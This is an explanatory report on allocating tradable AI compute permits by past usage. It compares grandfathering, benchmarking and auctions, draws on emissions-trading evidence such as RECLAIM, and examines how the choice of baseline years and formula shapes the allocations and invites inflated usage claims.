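# Allocating tradable compute permits by past usage and auditing the usage claims

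## Compute permits and allocation by past usage

A compute permit is a tradable right to use a stated amount of compute, the computation that developers use to train or run AI models, in a stated period. Under a permit scheme, a regulator caps the total for the period and issues permits that add up to the cap. A company that wants to use more compute than its permits allow must buy permits from a company willing to use less. The European Union has run a similar scheme for carbon emissions since 2005. As of November 2026, compute permits exist only in proposals.

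Every compute permit scheme needs a rule for who receives the permits at the start. Other fields commonly use grandfathering, which gives out permits free in proportion to past usage. The regulator picks a set of past years (the baseline period), asks each company for a record of its usage in those years with supporting evidence (its usage history), and divides the cap accordingly. In AI, companies would use old training logs and cloud bills to claim valuable permits. Three proposals for rationing compute with permits appeared in 2026, and all of them divide the permits some other way. A scheme that needed the support of legislators and the companies it covered might well use grandfathering anyway.

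### Compute, training and inference

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Data-centre operators more often count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The two do not convert at a fixed rate, because chips differ in speed and seldom run at full speed. To give a single figure for a mix of chips, analysts use equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

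In training, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its billions or trillions of parameters until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Training a large model is a single enormous job, while inference consists of a vast number of small jobs that continue for as long as the model has customers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives rough estimates of the compute used for each. The largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ FLOP. A model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for one exchange of 750 tokens (fragments of words), including both prompt and answer. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the paper's figure for OpenAI, a year of inference uses about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the total for one of the largest training runs. The true figure is probably higher because reasoning models write much more per answer.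 A scheme that covers only training or only inference therefore leaves out a great deal of computation.

### From issue to surrender

A permit scheme runs in fixed periods, such as a year. The regulator first decides whom the rules cover, for instance every company above a certain level of use, and sets the cap. It then issues the permits. During the period, companies track the compute they use and buy or sell permits as their plans change. At the end, each company reports its use, an auditor checks the report, and the company surrenders enough permits to cover that use, which the regulator then cancels. A company that falls short pays a penalty, which must be higher than the price of the missing permits or companies would have no financial reason to buy them. Many schemes also allow banking, which means carrying unused permits over to later periods.

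The cap limits compute use only if it is lower than what companies would have used anyway. In the EU's early carbon market, regulators issued more permits than emitters needed, a mistake known as over-allocation, and the price crashed, as Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. They later tightened the cap, and by his figure the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent.

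Bornstein and Bedi work out what trading does to a single company. They suppose that a company which uses x FLOP suffers a loss in model performance of 1/xᵏ, where the constant k governs how fast the loss shrinks as x grows, and that each FLOP costs it a in electricity, cooling and equipment. Without a permit scheme the company's best choice is

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now give the company permits for F FLOP and let it buy or sell at a price b per FLOP. Every FLOP it uses is then one that it cannot sell, so the cost of a FLOP rises from a to a + b, and the best choice becomes

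x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With invented values of k = 1 and b = a, usage falls by about 29 percent. This is little more than the observation that companies buy less of what costs more, and Bornstein and Bedi assume the price b, whereas in a real market trading would determine it. More interestingly, the company's usage x* does not depend on F, its number of free permits. F affects only how much the company earns from selling permits or pays to buy them (F − x*). If real markets behaved this way, the choice of allocation rule would change who gains or loses money but not how much compute companies use. However, the model assumes a company too small to move the price, and frontier AI has only a handful of large developers.

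Compute futures differ from compute permits, although both involve trading in compute. A future is a contract on a price. A company that expects to rent chips next year can use one to fix its costs, and a speculator can use one to bet on the rental rate. In August 2026 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for comments on such contracts, as Reuters reported in *US CFTC seeks comments on compute derivatives amid growing AI demand*. Two large exchange groups, CME and the Intercontinental Exchange, were awaiting approval for futures tied to indices of chip rental prices, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*. Traders can write as many futures as they can find counterparties for, and these contracts don't limit the total amount of computing. A fixed supply of permits does limit it, and a permit holder still has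 to own or rent the hardware. Permits would share one problem with futures. Compute varies by chip, server, location and rental period, so somebody has to define a standard unit before anyone can trade it.

### Capability rights

A regulator could also ration capability by issuing rights to train or deploy models above a stated level of measured capability. Capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP. Some of the current policy debate is already framed in terms of capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying the time at which AIs of a given capability level arrive, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use nearly the same definition for domestic regulation. But capability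 does not come in units that add up. Two permits for 10²⁵ FLOP make one permit for 2 × 10²⁵, whereas two rights to a middling model do not make a right to a strong one, so it is hard to say what a cap on total capability would mean or how a holder could sell half of a right. Capability is also harder to measure. Christoph prefers to regulate compute partly because judgements about a model's capabilities are subjective, while compute is a physical quantity that others can verify. A regulator could allocate capability rights by past capability, for example by reserving them for developers whose models had reached the stated level before a certain date.

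### Four ways of issuing permits

In grandfathering, each company's permits follow from its own past. Bornstein and Bedi write the rule as

A = γ × H.

A is the number of permits the company receives, and H is its historical usage, either in a baseline period or over its past generally. The scaling factor γ (gamma) is the same for every company and lies between 0 and 1. If the regulator has already fixed the cap, γ is the cap divided by the sum of all companies' H. The limit of 1 comes from emissions policy, which aims to shrink the total. A compute cap might well grow from year to year, and γ would then exceed 1. Each company's allotment would grow in proportion to increasingly old usage.

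Benchmarking gives out free permits according to output multiplied by a standard of efficiency:

A = O × B × C.

Here O is the company's output, such as tons of steel for a steelmaker. B is the benchmark, the amount of pollution the regulator allows per unit of output. California set its benchmarks at 90 percent of average efficiency, while other schemes base theirs on the best tenth of producers in each product area. C is an assistance factor, normally 1. A regulator can raise it for a company that might otherwise move abroad, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. A producer that pollutes less per unit than the benchmark has spare permits, and one that pollutes more has to buy them. The formula doesn't fix the total number of permits, because each company's A grows with its own output whatever the others do. A regulator who wants a cap has to scale down all the results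 to fit.

In an auction, the regulator sells the permits and keeps the money. The simplest rule is to give each company an equal share of the cap.

An invented example shows how much the results differ. The cap is 90 units. One incumbent used 70 units in the baseline period and now produces 40 units of output. A more efficient incumbent used 30 and also produces 40. A newcomer started after the baseline period and produces 10. The benchmark allows one unit of compute per unit of output, and C is 1.

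| | Past usage | Grandfathering (γ = 0.9) | Benchmarking | Equal shares | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | 70 | 63 | 40 | 30 | what it buys |
| Thrifty incumbent | 30 | 27 | 40 | 30 | what it buys |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | what it buys |

The large incumbent does best under grandfathering, partly because its wasteful usage in the baseline years earns it extra permits. The newcomer receives no permits under that rule and has to buy them. The regulator needs proof of past usage for grandfathering, proof of output for benchmarking, and only the bids for an auction.

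### The proposals of 2026

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to become more efficient, to reduce emissions and let smaller firms and academics earn money from efficiency. They would cap only inference, because it brings in the revenue and because they fear that a blanket cap on training would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage research. Companies above a threshold of use would receive free annual allowances in units of power, for example ten allowances of one megawatt each, which they could trade or bank. A company could run as many FLOP as its allowances divided by its power use per FLOP, so a more efficient company could do more with the same allowances.

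The paper rejects equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot operate on the same allotment as a start-up such as Harvey AI. It also rejects grandfathering, citing research that finds it less effective at encouraging investment in efficient technology and less popular with policymakers. It chooses benchmarking instead, with B as a standard of watts per FLOP. Because AI has no standard unit of output like a ton of steel, the paper defines output, O, as the number of FLOP each company uses, and it cites the EU's two-year rolling average as a model. This makes the allocation depend on recent usage, which a regulator would have to audit much as it would audit a baseline. It also weakens the incentive to limit usage. For a company exactly at the benchmark, an extra FLOP this year raises the average by half a FLOP in each of two later years, which brings in roughly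 as much permit allowance as the extra FLOP used up. The theorem does not account for this effect because it holds F fixed.

Christoph's article, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, is shorter and focuses on safety. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signals of capability, and cap the compute available for those runs. Independent evaluations would then set a risk multiplier for each developer. With invented numbers, a run of 100 units might require 80 permits from a developer with strong safeguards and 130 from one with weak safeguards. Safety work would therefore save a company money directly. Because the cap would limit risk-weighted compute, the raw total would rise above the nominal cap if most developers earned low multipliers. Christoph does not specify an allocation rule, but he counts on auction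 revenue to pay for audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure in countries that lack them. Enforcement would rely on random audits and escalating penalties. He concedes that developers might split their workloads to stay below the thresholds, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research.

The most ambitious proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an international agreement published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. Participating countries would cap their production of robots and compute, and companies would compete for the permits. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the central provision that permits to build either one are "sold to the highest bidder and can be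 freely traded". Citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. In Growiec and colleagues' analysis, this is equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. Ownership would stay as concentrated as before and only the proceeds would be shared, though companies would find it harder to evade a permit they must buy before building than a tax due afterwards.

The cap in Plan A is loose by the standards of climate policy. It allows production to grow fourfold a year and gives the United States alone a limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, according to a LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. That limit is 250 times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in May 2026. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months, the rate that Growiec and colleagues give for the growth of computing power behind today's frontier models. The cap would bind in the scenario because AI-run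 industry could otherwise expand even faster. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that ordinary consumer hardware might need its own cap-and-trade if its production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level.

The proposals ration different things. Bornstein and Bedi limit the running of models, Christoph limits large training runs, and Plan A limits the making of chips and robots, after which the owner of a chip needs no further permit of this kind to use it. An allocation by history would call for a different record in each case: inference logs, training logs, or figures for production. (Companies' division of their own compute is the target of two AI Futures Project posts of November 2026, Lifland's on verified disclosure and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on a ceiling for capabilities research.)

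### Why past usage is still the likely fallback

None of the three proposals allocates permits by past usage, but the record of emissions trading suggests that the people who draft a proposal seldom make the final decision on allocation. Most emissions schemes began with free permits. Bornstein and Bedi name the EU, China, California and South Korea among the leading systems that give allowances away, though some of these also auction a part. The usual reason is carbon leakage, in which companies move to places with laxer rules. Bornstein and Bedi expect a similar "AI leakage" if companies had to pay for their permits, but they offer this as a surmise, without data. Companies that had just spent tens of billions of dollars on chips would still make this argument to a legislature if they also had to buy permits to use them.

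If permits are free, there are fewer alternatives to allocating them by past usage. Equal shares would force the largest companies to turn users away. Benchmarking needs a measure of output that the industry and the regulator can agree on, and when Bornstein and Bedi looked for one, they returned to FLOP. Data on past usage, at least, seems to exist already. Compute is "metered, logged and billed", as Christoph puts it, and cloud providers track usage down to the GPU-hour. But those records are private. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a public estimate of how much compute five leading developers use, therefore has to rely on financial filings, analysts' estimates and disclosures of power capacity.

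There are reasons to doubt the prediction. Free allocation gives up auction revenue, which in Plan A helps fund a $45,000 dividend in 2032, and people who had heard of that sum might not want the money to go to AI companies. Free permits for incumbents could also reduce competition. And compute permits of any kind may never be adopted. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds that regulators rarely use tradable rights outside environmental and natural resources law. He lists airport landing slots, taxi licences, liquor licences and development rights as isolated exceptions, and writes that few if any proposals to extend trading to other fields have made progress.

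Past usage is also a less natural basis for agreement between countries than within one. The LessWrong review of Plan A predicts that the United States would object to national robot caps based on each country's holdings at the time of the agreement, because China is ahead in robots, while a per-capita limit would cut into China's lead. China would presumably object to similar caps on compute.

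## Whether allocation by past usage entrenches early entrants

A common objection to grandfathering is that it entrenches early entrants, who receive their permits free while later entrants have to buy from them. Economists usually reply that if permits trade freely, the initial allocation does not affect who finally uses them. This is true under fairly exact conditions. One is that sellers do not mind who buys, which looks doubtful when the companies holding permits compete with the companies that need them.

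### The independence property

The argument goes back to Ronald Coase, who held that people who can bargain at no cost will put a resource to the same use whoever owns it at the start. In *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972), David Montgomery applied this to pollution permits and proved that a competitive permit market meets the cap at the lowest total cost from any initial allocation. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011).

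Bornstein and Bedi's formula for a company's best level of usage does not include the number of free permits the company receives, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it.

An invented example illustrates the property. The cap is 100 units, and companies A and B hold permits for 60 and 40 units, in proportion to their past usage. C, a newcomer, holds none but could use 20 units and would pay up to 8 for each. A's least valuable 20 units are worth only 5 each to A, while B values all of its units at 10 each. So C buys 20 units from A at a price between 5 and 8 each, for a total between 100 and 160, and A, B and C end up using 40, 40 and 20 units. An auction would have led to the same usage, because A would have stopped bidding for its last 20 units once the price passed 5.

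However, C pays the public treasury in an auction, whereas under grandfathering it pays A. If the regulator reissues permits every year from the same baseline, C pays A every year. At a price of 8, that comes to 1,600 over ten years, for compute that A no longer uses. The allocation rule entrenches A in the sense that it gives A a lasting advantage, but the advantage is in wealth. The independence property concerns usage and doesn't address how wealth should be distributed.

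If the property holds in practice, and usage is the same however permits are allocated, legislators can hand out permits to win support without raising the cost of meeting the cap. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, write that free permits have played an essential role in securing political support for emissions trading.

### How an incumbent could shut out a newcomer

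Suppose now that C would also compete with A, drawing away customers and costing A 80 in profit. A would then want 180 for 20 units, or 9 a unit, to cover the 100 that its own usage is worth and the 80 in lost profit. C can pay at most 8 a unit, so no sale takes place and C stays out of the market, which economists call foreclosure. This is wasteful because the 20 units would have been worth 60 more to C than to A. Much of A's lost profit would have gone to customers through lower prices, so that part would not have been a loss to society.

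The result depends on whether another holder would sell to C. B would not, because it values its permits at 10 each. If B valued them at only 6 and did not compete with C, C could buy from B. A could try to buy B's permits first, but it would need all 40, since B would sell C whatever remained. At slightly more than 8 each, they would cost A over 320 and be worth at most 200 to it in use, so A would lose more than 120 to avoid a loss of 80.

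The risk of foreclosure also depends on how many companies share the loss from a new entrant. If C's entry cost four incumbents 20 each instead of costing A 80, an incumbent selling C 20 units worth 5 each would want only 120, or 6 a unit, which C could afford. The other three would lose from the sale but could not block it. Foreclosure is therefore a danger when one large holder would bear most of the loss from new competition, or when several holders jointly refuse to sell. Competition law forbids agreements to do this, but a tacit understanding among four or five companies would be hard to prove. Frontier AI has few large developers, and they sell similar products to the same customers, so the danger is greater there than in most industries where regulators have tried tradable permits.

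An auction does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the regulator gives A and B 40 units each and auctions the last 20. C bids 8 per unit, but A is willing to pay 9 and wins at just above 8, so C stays out as before. A pays the treasury about 160, which costs it the same as turning down C's offer of up to 160 under grandfathering.

Auctioning all permits under the cap at a single price makes exclusion more expensive. If A lets C in, the price settles at 5, the highest losing bid, and A pays 200 for 40 units. If A outbids C, the price rises to 8 on every unit, and A pays 480 for 60. A would spend an extra 280 to gain usage worth 100 and protect 80 of profit, so in this example it does better to let C in. It would still exclude C if entry threatened more than 180 of its profit. A regulator worried about exclusion would probably also want reserves for newcomers and limits on holdings.

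### Market power in the permit market

A company can distort a permit market just to sell permits at a higher price or buy them at a lower one, even if it faces no threat from rivals. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a market with one dominant company. If that company starts with more permits than it would use at a competitive price, it sells too few of them, to keep the price up. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down. The outcome is efficient only if the regulator gives the company exactly the number of permits it would have held in a competitive market. Allocation by past usage can come close to that number while usage is stable, but frontier compute grows so quickly that allocations based on shares from two or three years ago could be far from it.

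In *Auctioning vs. grandfathering in cap-and-trade systems with market power and incomplete information*, Alvarez and André (2013) model two companies, each with private information about its costs. The companies receive permits by auction or by grandfathering and then trade them, with the larger company setting the price. If the larger company has the same power in the auction, auctioning leads to higher total costs than grandfathering, whatever the two companies' costs are. If the auction neutralises that power, either method can lead to lower total costs. Auctioning tends to do better when the companies' costs differ widely, especially when the smaller company can cut emissions more cheaply. Neither kind of auction reaches the lowest possible cost, because the larger company takes the later trading into account when it bids.

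The model is about the cost of meeting a cap, and it is evidence against assuming that auctions solve every problem. Because both companies exist from the start, it does not show that grandfathering is safe for newcomers.

This kind of manipulation occurred in RECLAIM, the Los Angeles permit scheme for nitrogen oxides, which covered power stations along with other industry until the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence that some generators used their permit purchases to push up the price of electricity. Permit prices also shot up, and several facilities could not find enough permits to cover their emissions. In 2001 the regulators took the generators out of the market and charged them $7.50 per pound emitted above their allotment.

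### Trading costs, finance and conditions on permits

Trading itself costs something. Let V(x) be the value to a company of using x units of compute, F its free permits, b the market price, and T(x − F) the cost of buying x − F permits over and above their price. A buyer's profit is

V(x) − b(x − F) − T(x − F),

which is highest where

V′(x) = b + T′(x − F).

Here V′ is the value of one more unit of compute, and T′ is the trading cost of one more permit. Without trading costs, the right-hand side is b, so F drops out and the independence property holds. If T′ rises with each permit bought, a company with more free permits has a lower T′ and so uses more compute. Stavins (1995) derived results of this type in *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits*. A flat fee per permit has a smaller effect. Buyers pay the price plus the fee and sellers receive the price minus the fee, so a company that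 values one more permit at an amount between the two does not trade and uses exactly the permits the regulator gave it.

In RECLAIM's early years, brokers reported charging $150 a trade plus 3.5 percent of its value. That comes to 18.5 percent of a $1,000 purchase but under 4 percent of a $100,000 purchase. Fees like these would deter a university laboratory from buying a few extra permits but would be negligible for a frontier developer.

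The frontier developer might worry more about revealing its plans to rivals. *Allocation and Related Issues for Post-2012 Phases of the EU ETS*, a study for the European Commission by Harrison, Radov and Klevnas (2007), lists among the costs of trading the fear that a trade will show competitors how much a company produces or how efficiently. A developer that orders permits for a large training run reveals roughly how large the run will be to the seller, which may well be a rival. A broker or an anonymous exchange would help, but in a market with five buyers it would still be easy to guess who placed a very large order.

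Scarce finance also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. C has to find up to 160 before it earns any revenue, while A holds free permits worth 480 at a price of 8 and can perhaps borrow against them. This matters because lenders cannot easily judge an unproven company, and they charge for the risk. If they could judge it perfectly, they would back C whenever its usage was worth more than it cost. If borrowing adds a quarter to the cost of C's permits, the most it can offer falls from 8 to 6.4. It would still outbid A in the original example, but it would lose to an incumbent that valued its units at 7. C would need to borrow in an auction too, but there A would also have to pay for its permits.

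The independence property also requires that a company's allotment not depend on what it does later. Many regulators dislike giving permits to a company that has closed, so they cancel them. Suppose a failing incumbent holds free permits worth 80 a year. It would close and sell the permits if it could keep them, but if closing forfeits them, it will keep a token operation running as long as that loses less than 80 a year. Its engineers and chips then stay where they are of little use. Regulators can cause a similar problem by updating allotments from recent activity. In the US NOx Budget Program, as Fowlie and Perloff note, a company's production in one period determined its permits in the next. Each unit of output therefore earned a future subsidy, as an extra FLOP would under Bornstein and Bedi's two-year average.

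### The natural experiment in Los Angeles

It is hard to test whether free permits affect usage because regulators give more permits to companies that emit a lot, so the two are correlated whether or not one causes the other. For example, in *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, an early draft of their research on RECLAIM, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) concluded that allotments influenced emissions, and more strongly where trading costs were high. By 2008 they had found a way to separate cause from correlation, and their conclusion changed.

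The scheme began in 1994 with 392 facilities, most of them factories, that each emitted at least four tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Each permit covered one pound of emissions and was valid for one year, and facilities could not save unused permits for later years. The regulator gave out permits for free, based on each facility's past activity and how much it could feasibly cut its emissions. At the outset, it published every facility's allotment for future years. Between 1994 and 2000, the average facility's allotment fell by about 47 percent, in yearly steps.

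The regulators worried that every company would wait until the end of the year to buy its missing permits, and that prices would swing wildly. To prevent this, they divided the facilities at random into two groups. One group's compliance year began in January and the other's in July, and each facility's allotment fell at the start of its own year. So from January to June, facilities in the July group still had the previous year's higher allotment, which gave them about 13 percent more permits, on average, than they would have had in the January group. Because the groups were chosen at random, any resulting difference in emissions must have come from the permits.

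Fowlie and Perloff used quarterly data from 1994 to 2003 on 358 facilities, excluding power stations. In an ordinary regression, which does not separate cause from correlation, 10 percent more permits went with 4 to 5 percent more emissions. When they used only the differences in permits that came from the random grouping, their two main estimates were that 10 percent more permits changed emissions by −0.8 percent and −4.2 percent, and neither differed significantly from zero. For 2001 to 2003, when every facility's allotment fell at the same rate, even the ordinary regression showed no link, though the estimate was very imprecise because it covered so few years.

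All the estimates are highly uncertain. In one of the main ones, the standard errors imply that the true effect of 10 percent more permits could be anything from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 6 percent. The final version of the study, published in 2013, has slightly different numbers, with 376 firms and a 15 percent difference in permits. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, concludes that the study provides "support, but not proof" for the theory.

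The study's design limits its relevance to compute more than its imprecision does. The random grouping changed only when a facility received its permits, not the total it received over the whole programme. The study can therefore detect whether a temporary surplus makes a company careless, but Fowlie and Perloff acknowledge that it cannot detect how a permanently larger share affects a company's investment. It also does not examine market power. Permits were not very scarce in the early years, because the cap probably did not bind until 1998 or 1999. The data also contain no newcomers, because Fowlie and Perloff included only facilities that had received permits at the start. A company that arrived later had to buy permits or, in some cases, could draw on a special reserve for clean businesses that created jobs.

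European evidence points the same way and has a similar gap. In 2013, power producers in the EU carbon market lost their free permits in most member states, but ten countries could keep giving them out, according to *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-an-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* (Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues, 2024). *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compared the two groups of producers before and after the change. Those that lost their free permits bought more permits and, overall, emitted as before. Zaklan found weaker signs that the smallest emitters did react, but the replication mostly failed to confirm them.

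These studies make it fairly plausible that established companies in a broad market use about the same number of permits no matter who gets them free. But a leading AI developer that sold permits to a start-up might lose customers as a result, unlike a Los Angeles refinery that sold permits to a glassworks.

### A percentage limit on each company's own compute

A rule can preserve existing proportions between companies without permits or a baseline. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies shift compute from research that makes AI systems more capable to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that limiting the first kind of research to 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

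Suppose one company has 1,000 units of compute and another has 100, and each has been using 64 percent for capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure. The limit lowers the amounts they may use for this research from 640 and 64 units to 150 and 15. The absolute gap shrinks from 576 units to 135, but the ratio stays at ten to one. If progress depends on relative effort, the smaller company is about as far behind as it was. It may be worse off if some experiments have a minimum size. For example, both companies could run a 20-unit experiment before the limit, but now only the larger one can.

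The 15 percent limit would also be harder on a company that has no customers yet. A start-up that devotes 90 of its 100 units to capabilities research would have to find other work for 75 of them, while an established developer could use its spare chips to serve existing customers. But the limit is based on the compute a company has now, so a small company that raises money and buys more chips gets a higher limit at once, without needing a rival's consent. Under grandfathering with a fixed baseline, the same company could buy the chips and still lack permits to run them.

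### The case for honouring past usage

The practical argument for grandfathering is that companies resist a scheme less if it doesn't charge them for what they were already doing. Governments have usually given way to that resistance. In the first period of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, member states could auction up to 5 percent of their permits. Alvarez and André report that only four countries held auctions and only Denmark auctioned the full 5 percent. The more principled argument is that a new rule should compensate people who invested under the old one.

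However, compensating companies rarely takes all the permits. Producers pass much of the cost of permits on to their customers, even when the permits were free, because every permit they use is one they could have sold. Resources' *Allowance Allocation*, an overview of US climate policy, warns that free permits therefore often leave companies better off than before the policy. As an invented example, suppose that A would have to pay 480 for its 60 permits, recovers 240 by raising its prices, and loses 20 on usage it gives up because of the cap. A is then 260 worse off, which 33 free permits at a price of 8 would offset. Full grandfathering would give it all 60, for a windfall of about 220. Nobody knows how much of the cost AI developers could pass on. Strong competition would hold their prices down, so compensating them would take a larger share of the permits.

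Terry Anderson, Ragnar Arnason and Gary Libecap (2011), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that grandfathering fishing quotas can be more efficient than auctioning them. They argue that fishers create much of a fishery's value themselves, by finding stocks, investing in better methods and working together to protect the resource. The usual case for auctions treats that value as given and is only about who should have it. If fishers expect their record to earn them quota, their investments return more and their capital costs less, and an auction removes that extra return.

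Part of this carries over to compute. Developers did build the industry, and a government that auctioned off the right to run existing data centres might discourage companies from building more. But secure quotas also give fishers a reason to look after the stock. Developers would have no equivalent reason, because using compute does not deplete it. Developers who expect future permits to follow usage also have a reason to use more compute now, which would undermine a scheme meant to slow AI development. Fishers may likewise overfish to build up a record, but they have some reason to hold back because they deplete their own future catch.

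In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Luc Bovens (2011) bases a moral argument on John Locke's theory of property. Locke held that a person who works unowned land can come to own it, provided that enough and as good remains for everyone else. Bovens argues that countries that built their economies on emissions while the atmosphere seemed to have room for all acquired some claim to continue emitting, and that a later cap should give that claim some weight.

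The proviso is a problem for this argument, since regulators impose a binding cap exactly when there is no longer enough for everybody. A defender can answer that the earlier usage took nothing from anyone at the time, and that people have since organised their lives and businesses around it. The argument is in one way stronger for AI than for emissions, because developers paid for their chips while polluters used the air for free. But a permit gives a developer a share of a limited permission to do something the regulator considers risky, not the chips, which the developer already owns. Having taken more of that risk in the past is an odd reason to deserve a larger share. Locke's idea also rewards productive labour, whereas grandfathering rewards wasted compute too, so a strict Lockean might prefer to allocate by output.

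Harrison and colleagues list principles of fairness that people apply to allocation, including respect for existing rights of use, a level playing field, making polluters pay, and not penalising companies that cut back early. They say that many of these seem to conflict. Grandfathering respects existing rights of use but fits poorly with the other principles. In particular, a developer that limited its compute use for safety reasons during the baseline years would receive fewer permits as a result.

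### Current stock or equal shares per head

The same dispute arises more sharply between countries. Under an international cap, each government could ask for a share based on the compute its country already has, or on its population. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 mostly based limits on past emissions, setting those of industrial countries as percentages of their 1990 levels. Many critics have argued that each person has an equal claim to the atmosphere, so shares should follow population.

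With AI, the preferred principle may depend on which goods a government has in mind. The invented figures below describe two countries with very different populations.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 1,200 million |
| AI chips today | 75% | 25% |
| Robots today | 15% | 85% |
| Equal shares per head | 20% | 80% |

For chips, X wants shares based on current stock and Y wants them per head. For robots, their preferences are reversed. The United States and China are in much the same position. A negotiator could try trading a concession on chips for one on robots. Another possibility is a gradual transition, as in contraction and convergence, a climate policy proposal that starts from current shares and moves to equal shares per head by an agreed date. Over ten years, X's share of the chips would fall from 75 to 20 percent, or 5.5 points a year. X would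 have to believe that it could accept the final figure, and Y would have to believe that X would still honour the agreement in year nine.

The independence property is least likely to hold for trade between countries. If it did hold and national permits could be traded freely, the dispute would only be about money, because X could keep running most of the chips and pay Y for the right. But Alvarez and André cite work finding that market power is more of a problem when the traders are countries rather than companies. A government that regards AI as a military matter might also refuse to sell permits to its main rival at any price, whereas A's 80 of lost profit limited what C would have had to offer.

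Neither allocation by current stock nor equal shares per head does much for countries that are not competing in AI. A country with no large data centres would receive nothing under the first. Under the second, it might receive a large share but have no chips to use it on, so it would benefit only by selling. Such countries also have a claim to permits that does not depend on usage. If the cap exists because advanced AI endangers everyone, their people bear part of the risk too, and equal shares per head would at least pay them something for it.

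## Choosing the baseline years and the formula

A regulator allocating permits by past usage must choose which years count and how to convert usage into shares of the permits. In a mature industry, companies' shares change slowly, so most reasonable choices give similar results. But AI companies have increased their compute so quickly that the choice of years can largely determine how the permits are divided.

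Suppose a scheme covers only two companies, A and B. In three successive years, A used 100, 200 and 400 units of compute, and B used 10, 100 and 800. The regulator sets a cap of 1,000 units a year, below the 1,200 they used together in the third year.

| Baseline | A's share | A's permits | B's permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 91% | 909 | 91 |
| Second year | 67% | 667 | 333 |
| Average of all three years | 43% | 435 | 565 |
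| Average of each company's best two years | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Third year | 33% | 333 | 667 |

If the third year is the baseline, both companies have to cut their usage by a sixth or buy permits. If the first year is the baseline, A gets more than twice as many permits as it needs at its current rate, and B has to buy most of its permits from A. A could argue for the first year because it took the early risks, and B could argue for the third because the industry of the first year no longer exists.

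### One year or several

Usage in the most recent year is closest to what companies need now, so allocating permits by it leaves companies the least need to trade. But a company's usage in a single year can be unusual. It might have waited months for chips, or happened to run its largest training job in December instead of January. Averaging several years smooths out such accidents.

When usage grows fast, though, an average mostly reflects the last year. In the example, the last year accounts for 1,200 of the 1,610 units in the three-year total. If an industry's usage grows fourfold every year, the last of three years makes up 76 percent of the total and the first only 5 percent. Adding earlier years then changes little for most companies and mainly reduces the permits given to those that grew late.

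A best-years formula lets each company leave out its worst years. When usage rises every year, the best years are the latest ones. When usage fluctuates, the formula favours companies with uneven usage. Suppose one company uses 100 units in each of nine years, and another uses 300 in three of them and nothing in the other six. Both have used 900 units, but if the best three years count, the second gets three times as many permits. A developer that trains one very large model every few years and has few customers might have a record like the second company's, whereas serving users produces steady usage.

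### Amounts, shares and units

The regulator can also average each company's yearly shares instead of its yearly amounts. A's shares in the three years were 91, 67 and 33 percent. Their average is 64 percent, compared with 43 percent when averaging amounts. Averaging shares makes a unit of compute in the first year count about eleven times as much as a unit in the third, because the industry used about eleven times less compute in the first year.

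Averaging yearly shares rewards early users, but it gives the most weight to usage in the earliest years, which probably have the worst records. If B falsely claims another 10 units in the first year, its average share rises by 2.5 percentage points, which brings it 25 more permits a year. The same false claim would bring it fewer than 3 if the regulator averaged amounts instead of shares.

Another option is to set γ, the number of permits per unit of past usage, in advance, for example at 0.8. Companies then know how many permits their past usage will earn before anyone adds up the claims, but every additional claim increases the total number of permits and the risk of over-allocation. Dividing a fixed cap according to each company's share of past usage avoids this. It also gives companies a reason to look for inflated claims by others, since those claims reduce their own allocation.

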